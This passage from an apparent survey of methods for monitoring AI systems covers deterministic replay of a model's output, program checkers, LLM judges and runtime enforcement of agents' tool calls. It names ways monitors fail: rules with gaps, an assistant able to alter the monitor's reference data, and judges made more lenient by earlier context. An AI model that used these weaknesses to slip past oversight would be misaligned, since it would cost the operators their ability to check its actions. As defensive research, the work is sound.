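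If batching shifts no logit by more than ε, it can shrink the gap between two logits by at most 2ε, so it cannot change which is larger when the gap exceeds 2ε. For Llama-3.1-8B, the largest shift that Chu and colleagues measured on their calibration prompts was 0.91, which suggests a starting threshold of about 1.8. But when they used 2.0, only 98.3% of texts matched the deterministic reference. At 4.0, the next value they tried, all of them matched.

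The table compares the overhead of MarginGate with that of LLM-42, which checks every token. For each model, it uses the smallest value at which all texts matched. The last two columns show how much longer answers took than with ordinary decoding, in batches of eight.

| Model | Steps MarginGate verified | MarginGate | LLM-42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.56% | +29.0% | +64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15.05% | +23.9% | +47.5% |
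| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.15% | +49.8% | +50.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.50% | +84.5% | +72.0% |

Selective verification saves a lot for the first two models and almost nothing for the third. For the last, a reasoning model, it adds more overhead than checking everything. In that model, batching sometimes promoted tokens from outside the top 50, so a small gap between the top two tokens is a less reliable warning.

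MarginGate's guarantee is weaker than LLM-42's because it depends on a value chosen from tests. A single missed swap would trigger a false alarm in a monitor that requires an exact match. Chu and colleagues also tested only greedy decoding.

### Identical results on different types of GPU

Batch-invariant kernels and LLM-42 require the monitor's reference to run on the same type of GPU as the operator's system. Supporting different types is harder because the matrix circuits of different GPU generations round differently, even when the order of addition is fixed.

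ReproFuse, which Cooper and colleagues presented in September 2026, avoids those circuits by performing matrix multiplications on the GPU's general-purpose arithmetic units. These units follow a published standard, so they round the same way on every GPU that implements the standard correctly. ReproFuse also switches off the automatic search for the fastest kernel. Only the dimensions of the matrices determine how a kernel splits a sum, and the kernel always combines the partial sums in the same order.

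Cooper and colleagues ran seven test multiplications on an A100, an L40S and an H100, three Nvidia GPUs from different generations. ReproFuse produced results identical to the last bit on all three GPUs for all seven multiplications, while LayerCast did so for none. ReproFuse was also 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, because it reads the weights in bfloat16 and converts them to a wider format inside the processor.

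ReproFuse does not yet cover attention, normalisation or sampling. These omissions changed the text of only one answer across the twelve combinations of models and problem sets, but they affected the logits far more. The gap between the top two logits was identical at 98.4% of steps when comparing the A100 with the L40S, but at only 9.6% in comparisons with the H100. A monitor using a different type of GPU could therefore require identical text with few false alarms, but could not generally require identical logits.

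### Proving repeatability for a whole server

Batch size, the division of prompts and the reuse of stored work all vary on a busy server. Replay can add another difference, because the operator's system generates a response one token at a time, while a reference can process the finished response in a single pass, which is much faster. A monitor can compare the two exactly only if both methods give the same logits.

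Qin and colleagues tested these variations on SGLang's deterministic mode and on the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, another widely used serving program. They ran each mode with two attention kernels. On Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four combinations produced identical logits in all 784 comparisons. The fourth, in SGLang, matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between generating a text and processing it in one pass.

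On Gemma3-4B, all four combinations had mismatches under every kind of variation. One cause was an attention kernel that divided its work according to the longest text in the batch, so another customer's long request could change the logits. Qin and colleagues caution that the mismatches are not necessarily bugs, and many would leave the text unchanged. However, these mismatches would still cause false alarms in a monitor that compares hashes of logits.

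Tests can reveal such gaps but cannot show that none remain. In September 2026, Qin and colleagues therefore released Vosti, a serving program with a machine-checked proof that it meets their definition of determinism. The central claim is that the logits at each step depend only on the fixed configuration and the request's own text so far. Two requests with the same prompt and sampler state thus get the same logits and produce the same token. Their texts still match after that token, so the same reasoning applies to each later step.

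To prove the central claim, Qin and colleagues show that every stored result the server might reuse equals what it would get by recomputing that part of the text. A separate program checks that each kernel performs the same operations in the same order for a request, whether the request runs alone or in a batch. The proof for the server software is about 65,000 lines long, compared with 14,000 for the software itself.

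The proof still assumes that the compiler, the GPU and some of the checking software work correctly. It also assumes that certain numbers in the calculation stay finite, which Vosti does not check while it runs. Vosti supports only a single GPU and excludes mixture-of-experts models, so it does not cover many of the largest models. In tests on seven smaller models, all 5,488 comparisons gave identical logits. Vosti generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but it was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and the ordinary modes of both programs.

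### What an exact check requires of both sides

The commercial platform EigenAI already relies on exact matching (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, *EigenAI*, 2026). An operator deposits money, runs a request and publishes an encrypted record of the input and output. Anyone who doubts the result can have a committee repeat the computation, and the operator can lose the deposit if the outputs are not identical. The penalty is fair only if an honest operator's output always matches the committee's.

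The developers report that their deterministic kernels reach 95% to 98% of the speed of Nvidia's standard library. This figure compares kernels, not complete servers. It implies a much smaller slowdown than Thinking Machines or Gond and colleagues measured, although the kernels and test conditions differ.

Alves and colleagues found no mismatch in 10,000 runs on H100 GPUs. During testing, faulty memory did cause some outputs to vary, and turning on the memory's error correction fixed this. Tolerance-based checks might have missed such a small fault.

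The table summarises the methods. The costs come from different hardware and workloads, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Method | Held fixed | May vary | Measured cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | order of addition, GPU type, software | batch size | 24–36% fewer tokens per second in SGLang | identical logits, but tests found exceptions |
| LayerCast | FP32 arithmetic | batch size, GPU type | 2.3–4.7 times as long | swaps are rare |
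| LLM-42 | shape of the checking pass, GPU type | batch size | 48–72% longer (batches of 8) | identical tokens |
| MarginGate | verification threshold, deterministic kernels for close calls | batch size | 9–85% longer (batches of 8) | identical texts in calibration tests |
| ReproFuse | arithmetic and order of addition in matrix multiplication | GPU type, batch size up to 64 | 1.17–3.1 times as fast as LayerCast | identical matrix products |
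| Vosti | kernels, software, a single GPU | batch size, division of prompts, reuse of stored work | slower than SGLang's deterministic mode | proof of identical logits, under stated assumptions |
| EigenAI | GPU type, software, seed | machine, number of GPUs | kernels 2–5% slower (developers' figure) | identical outputs in 10,000 runs |

All of these methods need the operator's cooperation. A customer who receives only text cannot make the computation on a provider's server repeatable, and a provider that saves money by batching requests freely has a reason to refuse.

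The reference must also match the operator's system closely. Every EigenAI request specifies the seed, GPU type, driver version and exact software package. When Alves and colleagues compared an A100 with an H100, none of the outputs matched, although the logits differed by only about 10⁻⁷. An unannounced driver update could have the same effect. Two deterministic programs can also produce different outputs, since each may fix a different order of addition.

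A repeatable system can also be consistently wrong. Qin and colleagues give the extreme example of a server that returns zero for every logit and always selects the same token. This server satisfies their definition, and a reference running the same software would match its output exactly.

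## Checking one output against a rule for acceptable results

A monitor can check whether the delivered output y belongs to R(x), the set of acceptable outputs for the input x, without replaying the computation. Whether this relation, written R(x, y), holds depends only on x and y, so the server's load and the type of GPU make no difference to the check. The monitor needs neither a seed nor a reference.

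### A rule for the invoice assistant

Suppose a company allows its invoice assistant to make a payment only if the account belongs to an approved supplier, the amount is no more than the invoice total, and nobody has paid the invoice before. Runs A and B, which send €4,200 to the account on file, meet all three conditions. Run C sends the money to an account given in an email and fails the first condition.

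To apply these conditions, the monitor needs the supplier list, the invoice and the payment history, and it must get them from a place the assistant cannot alter. If the assistant can add accounts to the supplier list, it can make run C pass. The same problem occurs in ordinary software. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) point out in *Certifying Algorithms* that a faulty program may change its input before the check, so they recommend that the checker keep a private copy or control every change to the original.

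The monitor also has to assume that the input is valid. McConnell and colleagues distinguish a precondition, which the input must meet, from a postcondition, which links the output to the input. Binary search, for example, finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range. If it searches the list 3, 9, 7 for 7, it can report that 7 is absent and give as proof that 7 would have to lie between the neighbours 3 and 9. That proof would be valid only if the list were sorted. Similarly, paying a €9,000 invoice forged in an approved supplier's name meets all three of the company's conditions.

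### Program checkers

Checking results is most useful when it takes much less work than producing them. The theory of such checks goes back to the late 1980s and to Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*. Their program checker takes a program, one input and a number k that sets the level of confidence. Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, give Manuel Blum's original definition, which has two requirements:

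- If the program is right on every input, the checker answers "correct" with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ.
- If the program is wrong on this input, the checker answers "buggy" with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ.

With k = 10, each kind of error has a probability of at most about 0.1%. If the program is right on this input but wrong on others, the checker may give either answer.

Any solvable problem can be checked trivially by running a correct program and comparing the results. Kompella and Adleman exclude this method by requiring the checker's own work to take much less time than solving the problem. Their example is a calculation used in encryption, which finds the remainder when aᵇ is divided by m. The checker picks a random number f, uses the program to find the remainders for aᶠ and aᵇ⁺ᶠ, and tests whether multiplying the remainders for aᵇ and aᶠ, then dividing by m, leaves the remainder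 for aᵇ⁺ᶠ.

Dividing 3⁴ by 7 leaves a remainder of 4. To check this answer with f = 2, the checker also asks the program for 3² and 3⁶, which should return 2 and 1. The product 4 × 2 = 8 also leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7, so the answer passes. If the program had returned 5 for 3⁴, the product would be 10, which leaves a remainder of 3, and the checker would report a bug. The method relies on the program being right about most other exponents, so the checker tests that first. A monitor that can only observe outputs cannot use this method, because it requires sending the program extra requests.

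A program checker tests the software, hardware and operating system together, so it can catch a wrong remainder whether the cause is a programming error or a damaged chip.

### Answers that come with a proof

A certifying algorithm makes checking easier by returning a witness, a short proof that the answer is right. Suppose a host wants to seat guests at two tables so that no feuding guests sit together. If this is possible, the witness is a seating plan, and the checker looks for a feuding pair at the same table. If it is impossible, the witness is a closed chain with an odd number of guests, each feuding with the next. The simplest case is three guests who are all feuding with each other, since two of them would have to share a table. The checker only has to confirm that the chain has an odd number of guests and that the feuds are real. This check doesn't require knowing how the program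 found the chain or why one always exists when no seating plan works.

If the witness fails the check, either the answer or the witness is wrong, and the checker rejects both. If it passes, the answer is right for this input, although the program may still fail on others.

Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher became convinced of the method's value after a bug in their software library, LEDA. The library tested whether a network could be drawn on paper without crossing lines, and version 2.0 wrongly answered no for some networks. They corrected the test and made it return a witness. LEDA's checkers are much shorter than the programs they check. One program has 280 lines and its checker has 26, while the test for crossing lines has 900 and its checkers have 130. Short programs are easier to prove correct, and in *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification*, Rizkallah reports formal proofs for several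 LEDA checkers. In *Certifying Software Verification*, Beyer (2025) applied the idea to programs that verify other software. Oertel developed a formally verified checker that works with optimisation software without changing the software's reasoning.

Witnesses can be slow to produce or unavailable. Producing one makes the test for crossing lines 2 to 10 times slower. McConnell and colleagues knew of no witness for one standard problem, splitting a network in two by removing links with the least total weight.

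A complete record of the computation is also weak evidence that the answer is right. A checker can easily confirm that the program carried out the recorded steps, but this proves that the answer is right only if the program is correct. Replaying a language model has the same limitation, since nobody has proved that the model's answers are correct.

The invoice assistant could supply a simple witness by attaching the invoice number and the supplier's record number to each payment. The monitor would look up both in the company's own files. If the assistant attached the wrong number, the payment would fail the check, so the monitor would not have to rely on the assistant's explanation.

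### Freivalds' test for a matrix product

Some answers can be checked quickly without a witness if the checker uses random numbers. A well-known example, which Freivalds published in 1977, tests whether a matrix C is the product of two matrices A and B. The checker picks a list r of random zeros and ones, computes Br, multiplies the result by A, and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is correct, the two always agree.

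Take these matrices, with rows separated by semicolons:

A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (2 0; 1 3), AB = (4 6; 10 12).

Suppose a program returns C = (4 6; 10 13), with an error in the last entry. There are four equally likely choices of r:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | error escapes |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | error escapes |
| (0, 1) | (6, 12) | (6, 13) | error caught |
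| (1, 1) | (10, 22) | (10, 23) | error caught |

The check misses this error half the time, which is the highest miss rate for any wrong matrix. If C is wrong, at least one entry differs from the correct product by some nonzero amount d. With all the other random choices fixed, changing the one that multiplies this entry from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results by d, so the difference can be zero for at most one of the two values. A wrong product therefore passes one trial with probability at most 1/2 and k independent trials with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ, which is less than one in a million for 20 trials.

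The checker must choose r after the program has delivered C. If r were known in advance to be (1, 0), a program designed to cheat could put any numbers in the second column of C and still pass the check.

Each trial needs three multiplications of a matrix by a list of numbers. For matrices with 3,000 rows and columns, the usual method of computing the product takes 27 billion multiplications of single numbers. One trial takes at most 27 million, so 20 trials take at most a fiftieth of the work. Language models spend most of their time multiplying matrices, but a monitor that sees only the model's output could not use this test unless the operator also gave it the matrices.

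Floating-point arithmetic weakens the guarantee because A(Br) and Cr add the same numbers in different orders. For example, the matrices A = (1 1; 0 1) and B = (1230 4; 0 4) have the exact product C = (1230 8; 0 4). On a computer that keeps three significant digits, with r = (1, 1), the first entry is 1,240 for Cr and 1,230 for A(Br), so an equality test would reject the correct product.

The checker could allow a difference of 10, but then it would also accept (1230 12; 0 4), in which the 8 has become a 12. This error passes for all four choices of r, so repeating the trial never catches it. With a tolerance of t, the bound of one half applies only to errors larger than about 2t, because a smaller error can stay within the tolerance whether the random choice is 0 or 1. Since t limits which errors the test can catch, it has to be based on the size of honest rounding differences.

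### What a finite record can settle

The monitor can check each payment against the invoice rule immediately. Other rules concern everything a system ever does, but a monitor has only a finite record. Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens.

Bollig defines a safety property as one where every execution that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can put right. The rule against paying an invoice twice is a safety property, because nothing that happens after the second payment can undo the violation. With a liveness property, any finite beginning can still be continued in a way that satisfies it. For example, if a company must eventually pay an invoice and hasn't done so after a year, it could still pay tomorrow.

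The table shows what a monitor can conclude about four rules while the system is still running, with new invoices continuing to arrive.

| Rule | When the monitor can accept | When the monitor can reject |
|---|---|---|
| The company never pays an invoice twice | never | at the second payment |
| The company eventually pays invoice 117 | when it pays | never |
| The company eventually pays every invoice | never | never |
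| The company pays every invoice within 30 days | never | when an invoice is unpaid after 30 days |

Without the verdict "undecided", the monitor's verdict would be a guess in every other case. For the third rule, the monitor would stay undecided forever, because no continuation of any record could lead to a final verdict. Bollig calls such records "ugly".

The fourth rule replaces "eventually" with a deadline, which turns a liveness property into a safety property. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, give a similar example in which a second signal must follow the first within five time steps. A deadline makes violations detectable, but a legitimate payment that takes 31 days raises a false alarm.

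Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) showed that a security mechanism can enforce only safety properties if all it does is watch a program's steps and stop the program before a forbidden one. For example, it can keep a user out of a file, but it cannot ensure that a user eventually gets access.

A monitor can also be undecided because it lacks information. In Bollig's framework, it gives a final verdict only if every execution that fits its observations would lead to that verdict. If the supplier database is offline when the assistant makes a payment, the monitor cannot tell whether the account is approved, so the correct verdict is "undecided" even though the rule is exact.

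### Rules that require judgement

Some rules cannot be written as exact conditions, such as a company's requirement that its assistant's messages to suppliers not be misleading. If the assistant writes "€4,200 is on its way" after scheduling the transfer for next month, a database lookup cannot determine whether the message is misleading. The monitor has to use a trained classifier or another language model as a judge. Its verdicts can vary for the same reasons as the outputs it checks, including random sampling and server load.

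A judge's verdict can also depend on what the judge did earlier. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, asked three language models to look for errors in 465 mathematical solutions that people had verified as correct, so any error a model reported was a false alarm. Each model judged every solution eight times at a temperature of 0.7. With no earlier conversation, the three models gave false alarms in 18.5%, 23.2% and 69.1% of their verdicts.

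Mazaheri and Mazaheri then put an earlier exchange before the same request. In that exchange, the model had checked a different solution and responded to a request to repair it. This lowered the false alarm rate by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with an unrelated exchange of similar length, across all three models and all five wordings of the instructions. The text of the request was identical in both cases, so the same solution could pass or fail depending on the model's previous task.

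A lower false alarm rate can mean that a judge has become more accurate or merely more lenient. To find out which, Mazaheri and Mazaheri also tested solutions that contained errors. With the repair exchange, the models caught 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points fewer of the faulty solutions than with no earlier conversation, while false alarms fell by 2.8 to 6.5 points. Mazaheri and Mazaheri concluded that the models had become more lenient. They found no clear improvement in the models' ability to tell correct solutions from faulty ones, although their test for this was less sensitive. The leniency happened to help here, because most of the false alarms that one of the two researchers checked by hand were mistakes. Of the 50 checked, 41 were plainly wrong and 8 were defensible but strict.

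The direction of the shift is hard to predict. Mazaheri and Mazaheri excluded two further models from the main analysis because these had barely responded to changes in how the task was framed. In one of them, the repair exchange raised false alarms by 1.6 points. Mazaheri and Mazaheri also cite a 2026 study by Temkit, covering 84,088 calls to twelve models, in which judgements drifted towards the tone of the preceding conversation. By that account, an earlier audit that found an error should make a judge stricter, but in the model that provided the clearest test, it made the judge more lenient.

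These results show that an error rate measured in one context may not hold in another. They come from mathematics and from models that anyone can download, so they don't show how often a leading commercial model would misjudge a supplier message.

### Making a judge more consistent

The simplest precaution is to start every judgement in a new conversation with the same instructions, so that earlier cases cannot influence the verdict. The judge then also loses any useful information from those cases.

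Deterministic kernels remove the variation due to server load but slow the server down. If the seed were also fixed, the judge would always give the same verdict on the same text. That verdict could still be wrong, and a small change in the instructions could reverse it. In one of the models that Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested, an explicit instruction to be strict raised the false alarm rate by 12.3 points.

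Letting the judge reason before it answers had a larger effect on accuracy. It cut the false alarm rate from 18.5% to 6.3% in one model and from 23.2% to 5.9% in another, but required about 18 times as many output tokens. The earlier repair exchange still lowered false alarms by about a fifth.

A monitor can also collect several verdicts and take the majority, or leave a case undecided when they are split. Suppose a judge flags an acceptable message with probability 20% and an unacceptable one with probability 90%, and its verdicts are independent. The table shows the resulting error rates per message.

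| Procedure | Acceptable messages rejected | Unacceptable messages accepted | Left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 20% | 10% | none |
| Majority of three | 10.4% | 2.8% | none |
| Majority of five | 5.8% | 0.9% | none |
| Five verdicts, undecided if two or three are flags | 0.7% | 0.05% | 25.6% of acceptable, 8.1% of unacceptable |

Five verdicts cost five times as much as one. If the assistant sends 990 acceptable messages in a month, someone also has to read the 250 or so that fall in the undecided band.

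The table assumes that every acceptable message has the same 20% chance of a flag. If the judge instead always flags a fifth of the acceptable messages and never flags the others, its false alarm rate is also 20%, but voting changes nothing because all five verdicts on each message agree. An operator can check which pattern is closer to the truth by submitting each message in a test set to the judge several times.

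### When the rule is harder to write than the output

The main objection to all these methods is that a check cannot catch errors that its rule allows. McConnell and colleagues give the example of a sorting checker that tests only whether the output is in order. It would accept a program that throws away the input and returns 1, 2, 3, so the rule must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. The invoice rule has a similar gap, because it accepts a payment of €42 on a €4,200 invoice.

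People can usually fix such gaps once they notice them, but some rules are as hard to apply as the task itself. To catch the overpayment in the Bank-World task about business partners, a monitor would have to know each partner's correct share, which is the answer to the task. For open-ended work, writing the rule can be harder than producing the output. To specify a good summary of a 40-page contract, someone has to decide which clauses matter, and that is most of the work of summarising it.

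McConnell and colleagues describe an extreme case. A program receives descriptions of ten other programs and must guess whether each will ever stop running. The output counts as correct if at least one guess is right. Guessing by coin toss meets this rule with probability 1,023/1,024, but there seems to be no way to check whether a given output does.

A rule that every correct output must satisfy can be valuable even if some wrong outputs also satisfy it. An old method for checking multiplication, which al-Khwarizmi described in his book on algebra, adds the digits of each number until one digit remains. For 12 × 13 = 156, the factors reduce to 3 and 4. Their product is 12, which reduces to 3, and so does 156. The answer 157 must be wrong because it reduces to 4. But the method would accept 165, which also reduces to 3, and repeating the check would not catch the error.

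The digit-sum check compares remainders after division by 9, so it misses 165, which differs from the correct product, 156, by exactly 9. A checker that divides by a randomly chosen prime number has a good chance of catching such errors. Dividing by 7, for instance, leaves a remainder of 2 for 156 and 4 for 165.

A company's payment rule also has fixed gaps, but no random number can close them. A dishonest supplier who knows the rule can split an inflated charge into several invoices that each pass. If the rule states a necessary condition and the monitor's records are accurate, every rejected payment is unacceptable, but an accepted one may still be wrong in a way nobody thought to prohibit. People can look for such gaps by examining a random sample of accepted payments, although for open-ended work they face the same difficulty in deciding what is acceptable.

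## Checking actions before they take effect

If the invoice assistant sends €4,200 to the wrong account, a "reject" verdict an hour later does not recover the money. To prevent the loss, the monitor has to intercept the payment command at the output interface and decide whether to release, alter or replace it. Computer scientists call this runtime enforcement, and engineers who build aircraft and robots often call it runtime assurance.

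*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student pilot lost consciousness during a tight turn in an F-16 in May 2016. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

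The designers of that system did not have to predict what a pilot would do. In Hobbs and colleagues' scheme, a primary controller proposes a command, and the safety mechanism passes on the safe command closest to it. The primary controller may be a person, a neural network or a conventional program. It may also propose different commands when the same situation recurs, because the mechanism checks what each command would lead to.

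### A simple controller behind a complex one

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. It combines a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that selects which one has control. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* introduces the idea with a sorting program. A fast, unverified program may rearrange the items in a list but cannot add, change or delete any. If it finishes on time and the list is in order, the system uses its result. Otherwise, a slow but verified program sorts the list.

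Commands to a machine are harder to judge than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether a particular movement of an aircraft's rudder is correct. The monitor in a Simplex system therefore checks only whether the aircraft would remain in a state that the simple controller can handle. It rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts all others. Sha cites the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is new and complex. Its backup uses control rules from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the conditions in which the backup can keep it stable.

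The original design protects only against faults in the complex controller, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out. If an operating system crash also stops the monitor or the simple controller, the protection fails. The design also requires engineers to prove in advance that the simple controller is safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replaced that proof with checks made while the system runs, so that even a neural network can serve as the backup.

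After a takeover, the monitor can return control to the complex controller once the system is safe and stable, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes. Some systems do this as soon as that happens, while others wait for a separate release condition. An immediate return interferes less, but control will switch back and forth if the complex controller keeps making the same mistake.

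### How early the monitor has to act

A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour has not yet broken a rule against collisions, but no command can prevent the crash. Hobbs and colleagues use this example to distinguish the states that satisfy a rule now from the smaller set of states in which the backup controller can keep satisfying it. The monitor has to intervene before the system leaves the smaller set.

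Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The monitor and the brakes need 0.5 seconds to respond, after which the vehicle slows by 5 m/s every second. For a speed v, a delay t and a deceleration a, the stopping distance is

v·t + v²/(2a) = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 m.

If the distance sensor can be wrong by up to 2 m, a reading of 52 m may mean a true distance of 50 m, so the monitor must intervene at a reading of 52 m. If the true distance is 54 m, the vehicle brakes 4 m earlier than necessary. The half-second must also include the wait for the next sensor reading, because the vehicle travels 2 m in a tenth of a second.

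Other errors can matter more. If the true speed is 21 m/s, the vehicle needs 54.6 m to stop. If the road is slippery and the brakes achieve only 2.5 m/s², it needs 90 m. A monitor that still used 5 m/s² and braked at a true distance of 50 m would let the vehicle hit the obstacle at about 14 m/s.

A designer could cover all these cases with a very large margin, but the vehicle would then brake hard unnecessarily. Rueß and Burton note that emergency braking can cause severe harm and that a manhole cover can produce a false radar reflection. In *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, Rushby calls false alarms a danger as well as a nuisance.

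### Measuring the distance to a violation

Signal temporal logic is a notation for rules about quantities that change over time, such as a rule that two aircraft must always stay at least 30 m apart. Each recording gets a robustness value, which measures how far it is from breaking the rule. Here, the robustness at each moment is the distance minus 30 m, and the robustness of the whole recording is the smallest of these differences. If the distances are 41, 36, 33 and 38 m, the differences are 11, 6, 3 and 8 m, so the robustness is 3 m. A negative value means the aircraft came too close.

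The same method works for more complicated rules. If two conditions must both hold, the robustness is the smaller of their values, and if either is enough, it is the larger. When a rule combines metres with kilometres per hour, someone has to choose a common scale, and the result depends on that choice.

If every distance reading can be wrong by up to 2 m, the smallest difference can also be wrong by up to 2 m. A measured robustness of 3 m then guarantees a true value of at least 1 m, and the monitor can accept the recording. If the readings can be wrong by up to 4 m, the true value could be −1 m, so the correct verdict is "undecided". The monitor can therefore accept only when the robustness exceeds the measurement error.

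To prevent a violation, the monitor has to apply the rule to the aircraft's predicted positions, including those on the path they would follow if the backup took over. A robustness value calculated from past readings is not enough, because two aircraft with a robustness of 3 m may be flying apart or closing at 50 m/s.

### Checking a choice against a verified model

Predictions need a model of the system, and ModelPlex builds monitors from such models. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, explain the method with a water tank. The controller measures the water level x, chooses a flow f, and runs again after at most ε seconds. The model does not prescribe one correct flow. It allows any choice that satisfies

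−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε,

where m is the maximum level and a negative flow drains the tank. With theorem-proving software, engineers can prove that the tank never overflows as long as every choice stays within these limits.

Suppose a 100-litre tank contains 98 litres and a controller sets the inflow every four seconds. The highest permitted inflow is then 0.5 litres per second. One controller might choose 0.1 and another 0.5, and the monitor accepts both. It rejects 0.7, which would bring the level to 100.8 litres before the controller ran again, and substitutes an inflow that the engineers have proved safe. If the monitor checked only whether the tank had overflowed, it would accept 0.7 and detect the overflow only after it happened.

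The real tank may also behave differently from the model. After four seconds at 0.5 litres per second, the level should be 100 litres. ModelPlex compares the measured level with this prediction, allowing some margin for error. If the difference exceeds that margin, perhaps because of a faulty valve, the safety proof no longer applies to this tank, and the system switches to its fallback.

By then, the tank may already have overflowed. Another ModelPlex monitor therefore checks in advance whether a command would remain safe if the actual flow deviated from it by a limited amount. If the true inflow can exceed the command by 0.1 litres per second, the highest safe command falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Mitsch and Platzer stress that a limit is essential, because no guarantee is possible if the real system can deviate from the model without limit.

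### Shields for learned controllers

A shield applies the same principle to controllers that learn by trial and error. Könighofer and colleagues describe how to compute a shield from a safety rule and a model of the environment. The software treats the problem as a game that the environment wins if the controller ever violates the rule. In each state, the shield allows every action after which the controller can still avoid a violation forever, however the environment responds, and blocks the rest.

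Suppose a delivery robot must never run out of power away from its charger, and each step uses one unit of charge. With six units left and the charger four steps away, the robot can move in any direction. With four units left at the same distance, the shield allows only a step towards the charger. The robot has not yet broken the rule, but any other step would make breaking it unavoidable.

A pre-shield removes unsafe actions from the controller's options before it chooses, while a post-shield lets the controller choose and then replaces the action if it is unsafe. If chance affects the outcome, avoiding every violation may be impossible, so a probabilistic shield blocks an action when the probability of staying safe afterwards falls below a threshold.

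Shields are hard to apply to large problems because the software has to analyse every action in every state that the controller could reach. Könighofer and colleagues cite an alternative that analyses only the next few steps while the system is running. This analysis has no upper limit on how long it takes, so it suits only systems that can safely pause until it finishes.

### Rules for an agent's tool calls

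A software agent's actions, such as payments, can usually be delayed by a few milliseconds without harm, so a monitor can hold every tool call while it checks the call against a set of rules. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing such rules. Each rule names an event, the conditions to check and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money, a rule can check whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, ask the user to confirm. The other responses are to stop the agent, carry out a predefined action, or tell the language model about the violation and let it plan a correction.

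Wang and colleagues wrote their own rules and tested them on three kinds of agent. A household robot received instructions from ten hazardous categories, such as pouring water onto a laptop. It completed up to 79% of the tasks in a category without the rules and none with them. A single rule, which allowed the robot to pour liquid only onto objects on a list, covered 96 of the 250 hazardous cases. With the rules, the share of harmless tasks the robot completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. The rules for an autonomous vehicle prevented violations in all eight traffic scenarios.

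The results for an agent that writes and runs programs were more mixed. It received 750 risky instructions and tried to run a program for 422 of them. The rules flagged 333 of these programs. In two categories, with 58 programs between them, the agent had not included the fault that the instruction asked for, so the rules had nothing to flag. They flagged about 91% of the programs in the other categories. Wang and colleagues inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 to be harmless. They had written the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so these results are weak evidence of how well the rules would catch risks that nobody has described.

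Rules written by OpenAI's model o1 worked less well, preventing violations in only five of the eight traffic scenarios. One rule made the vehicle stop abruptly when an obstacle came within five metres, which it would cover in a quarter of a second at 20 m/s. For the household robot, another rule banned pouring, even to water a plant. Wang and colleagues report that the robot rules stopped 95.56% of the risky cases, but they also report a recall of 70.96%. Recall normally means the share of risky cases caught, so it is unclear whether the rules missed 4% or 29% of them.

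Checking different rules may also require different information. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) presents a system that connects several monitors to the same agent. In the main test, an agent responded to computer incidents. One monitor allowed a repair only if someone had approved it within the last six recorded steps and the agent had saved a checkpoint within the last three. This monitor also blocked reports that a separate check had classified as secret. A second monitor read each report and its destination.

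Six of the 34 requests were unsafe. Each monitor alone let two unsafe requests through, but together they blocked all six without blocking any of the 28 safe ones. Ferrando constructed the requests to exercise the rules, and they came from a script with no language model involved. The test therefore shows that the monitors work together, but it does not provide an error rate for real agents.

In another test, Ferrando removed the labels that showed which incident each event belonged to. The monitor then accepted a report on one incident because someone had approved a different one. When the monitor had access to the reports but not the approvals, it blocked both legitimate reports. An agent's own claim of approval did not count as evidence in either case.

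The checks take little time. In Ferrando's measurements, the first monitor added about 0.28 milliseconds to a tool call, and eight monitors added 0.87 milliseconds. These monitors returned their results immediately, so the figures cover only the time needed to connect them. The conditions of Wang and colleagues' rules took less than 3 milliseconds to check, while the program-writing agent took 25.4 seconds on average to complete a run. The delay is much longer if a check needs a response from a person or another language model.

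### What the agent attempted and what happened

A tool call is only an attempt to change something. The bank may refuse a €4,200 payment that the invoice assistant orders. It may also make the payment but lose its connection before confirming it. If the assistant assumes the payment failed and sends the command again, the supplier receives €8,400. A command may also have effects that are not specified in it, such as an overdraft fee.

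Ferrando keeps attempted actions separate from completed effects. Suppose the monitor blocks a payment because the account number is wrong, and the assistant then submits the correct one. If the monitor has recorded the blocked attempt as a payment, it will reject the corrected payment as a duplicate. The monitor may also allow a real duplicate if a payment goes through but its confirmation is lost and nothing is recorded. The record of attempts is useful for audits because it shows that the assistant tried to pay the wrong account.

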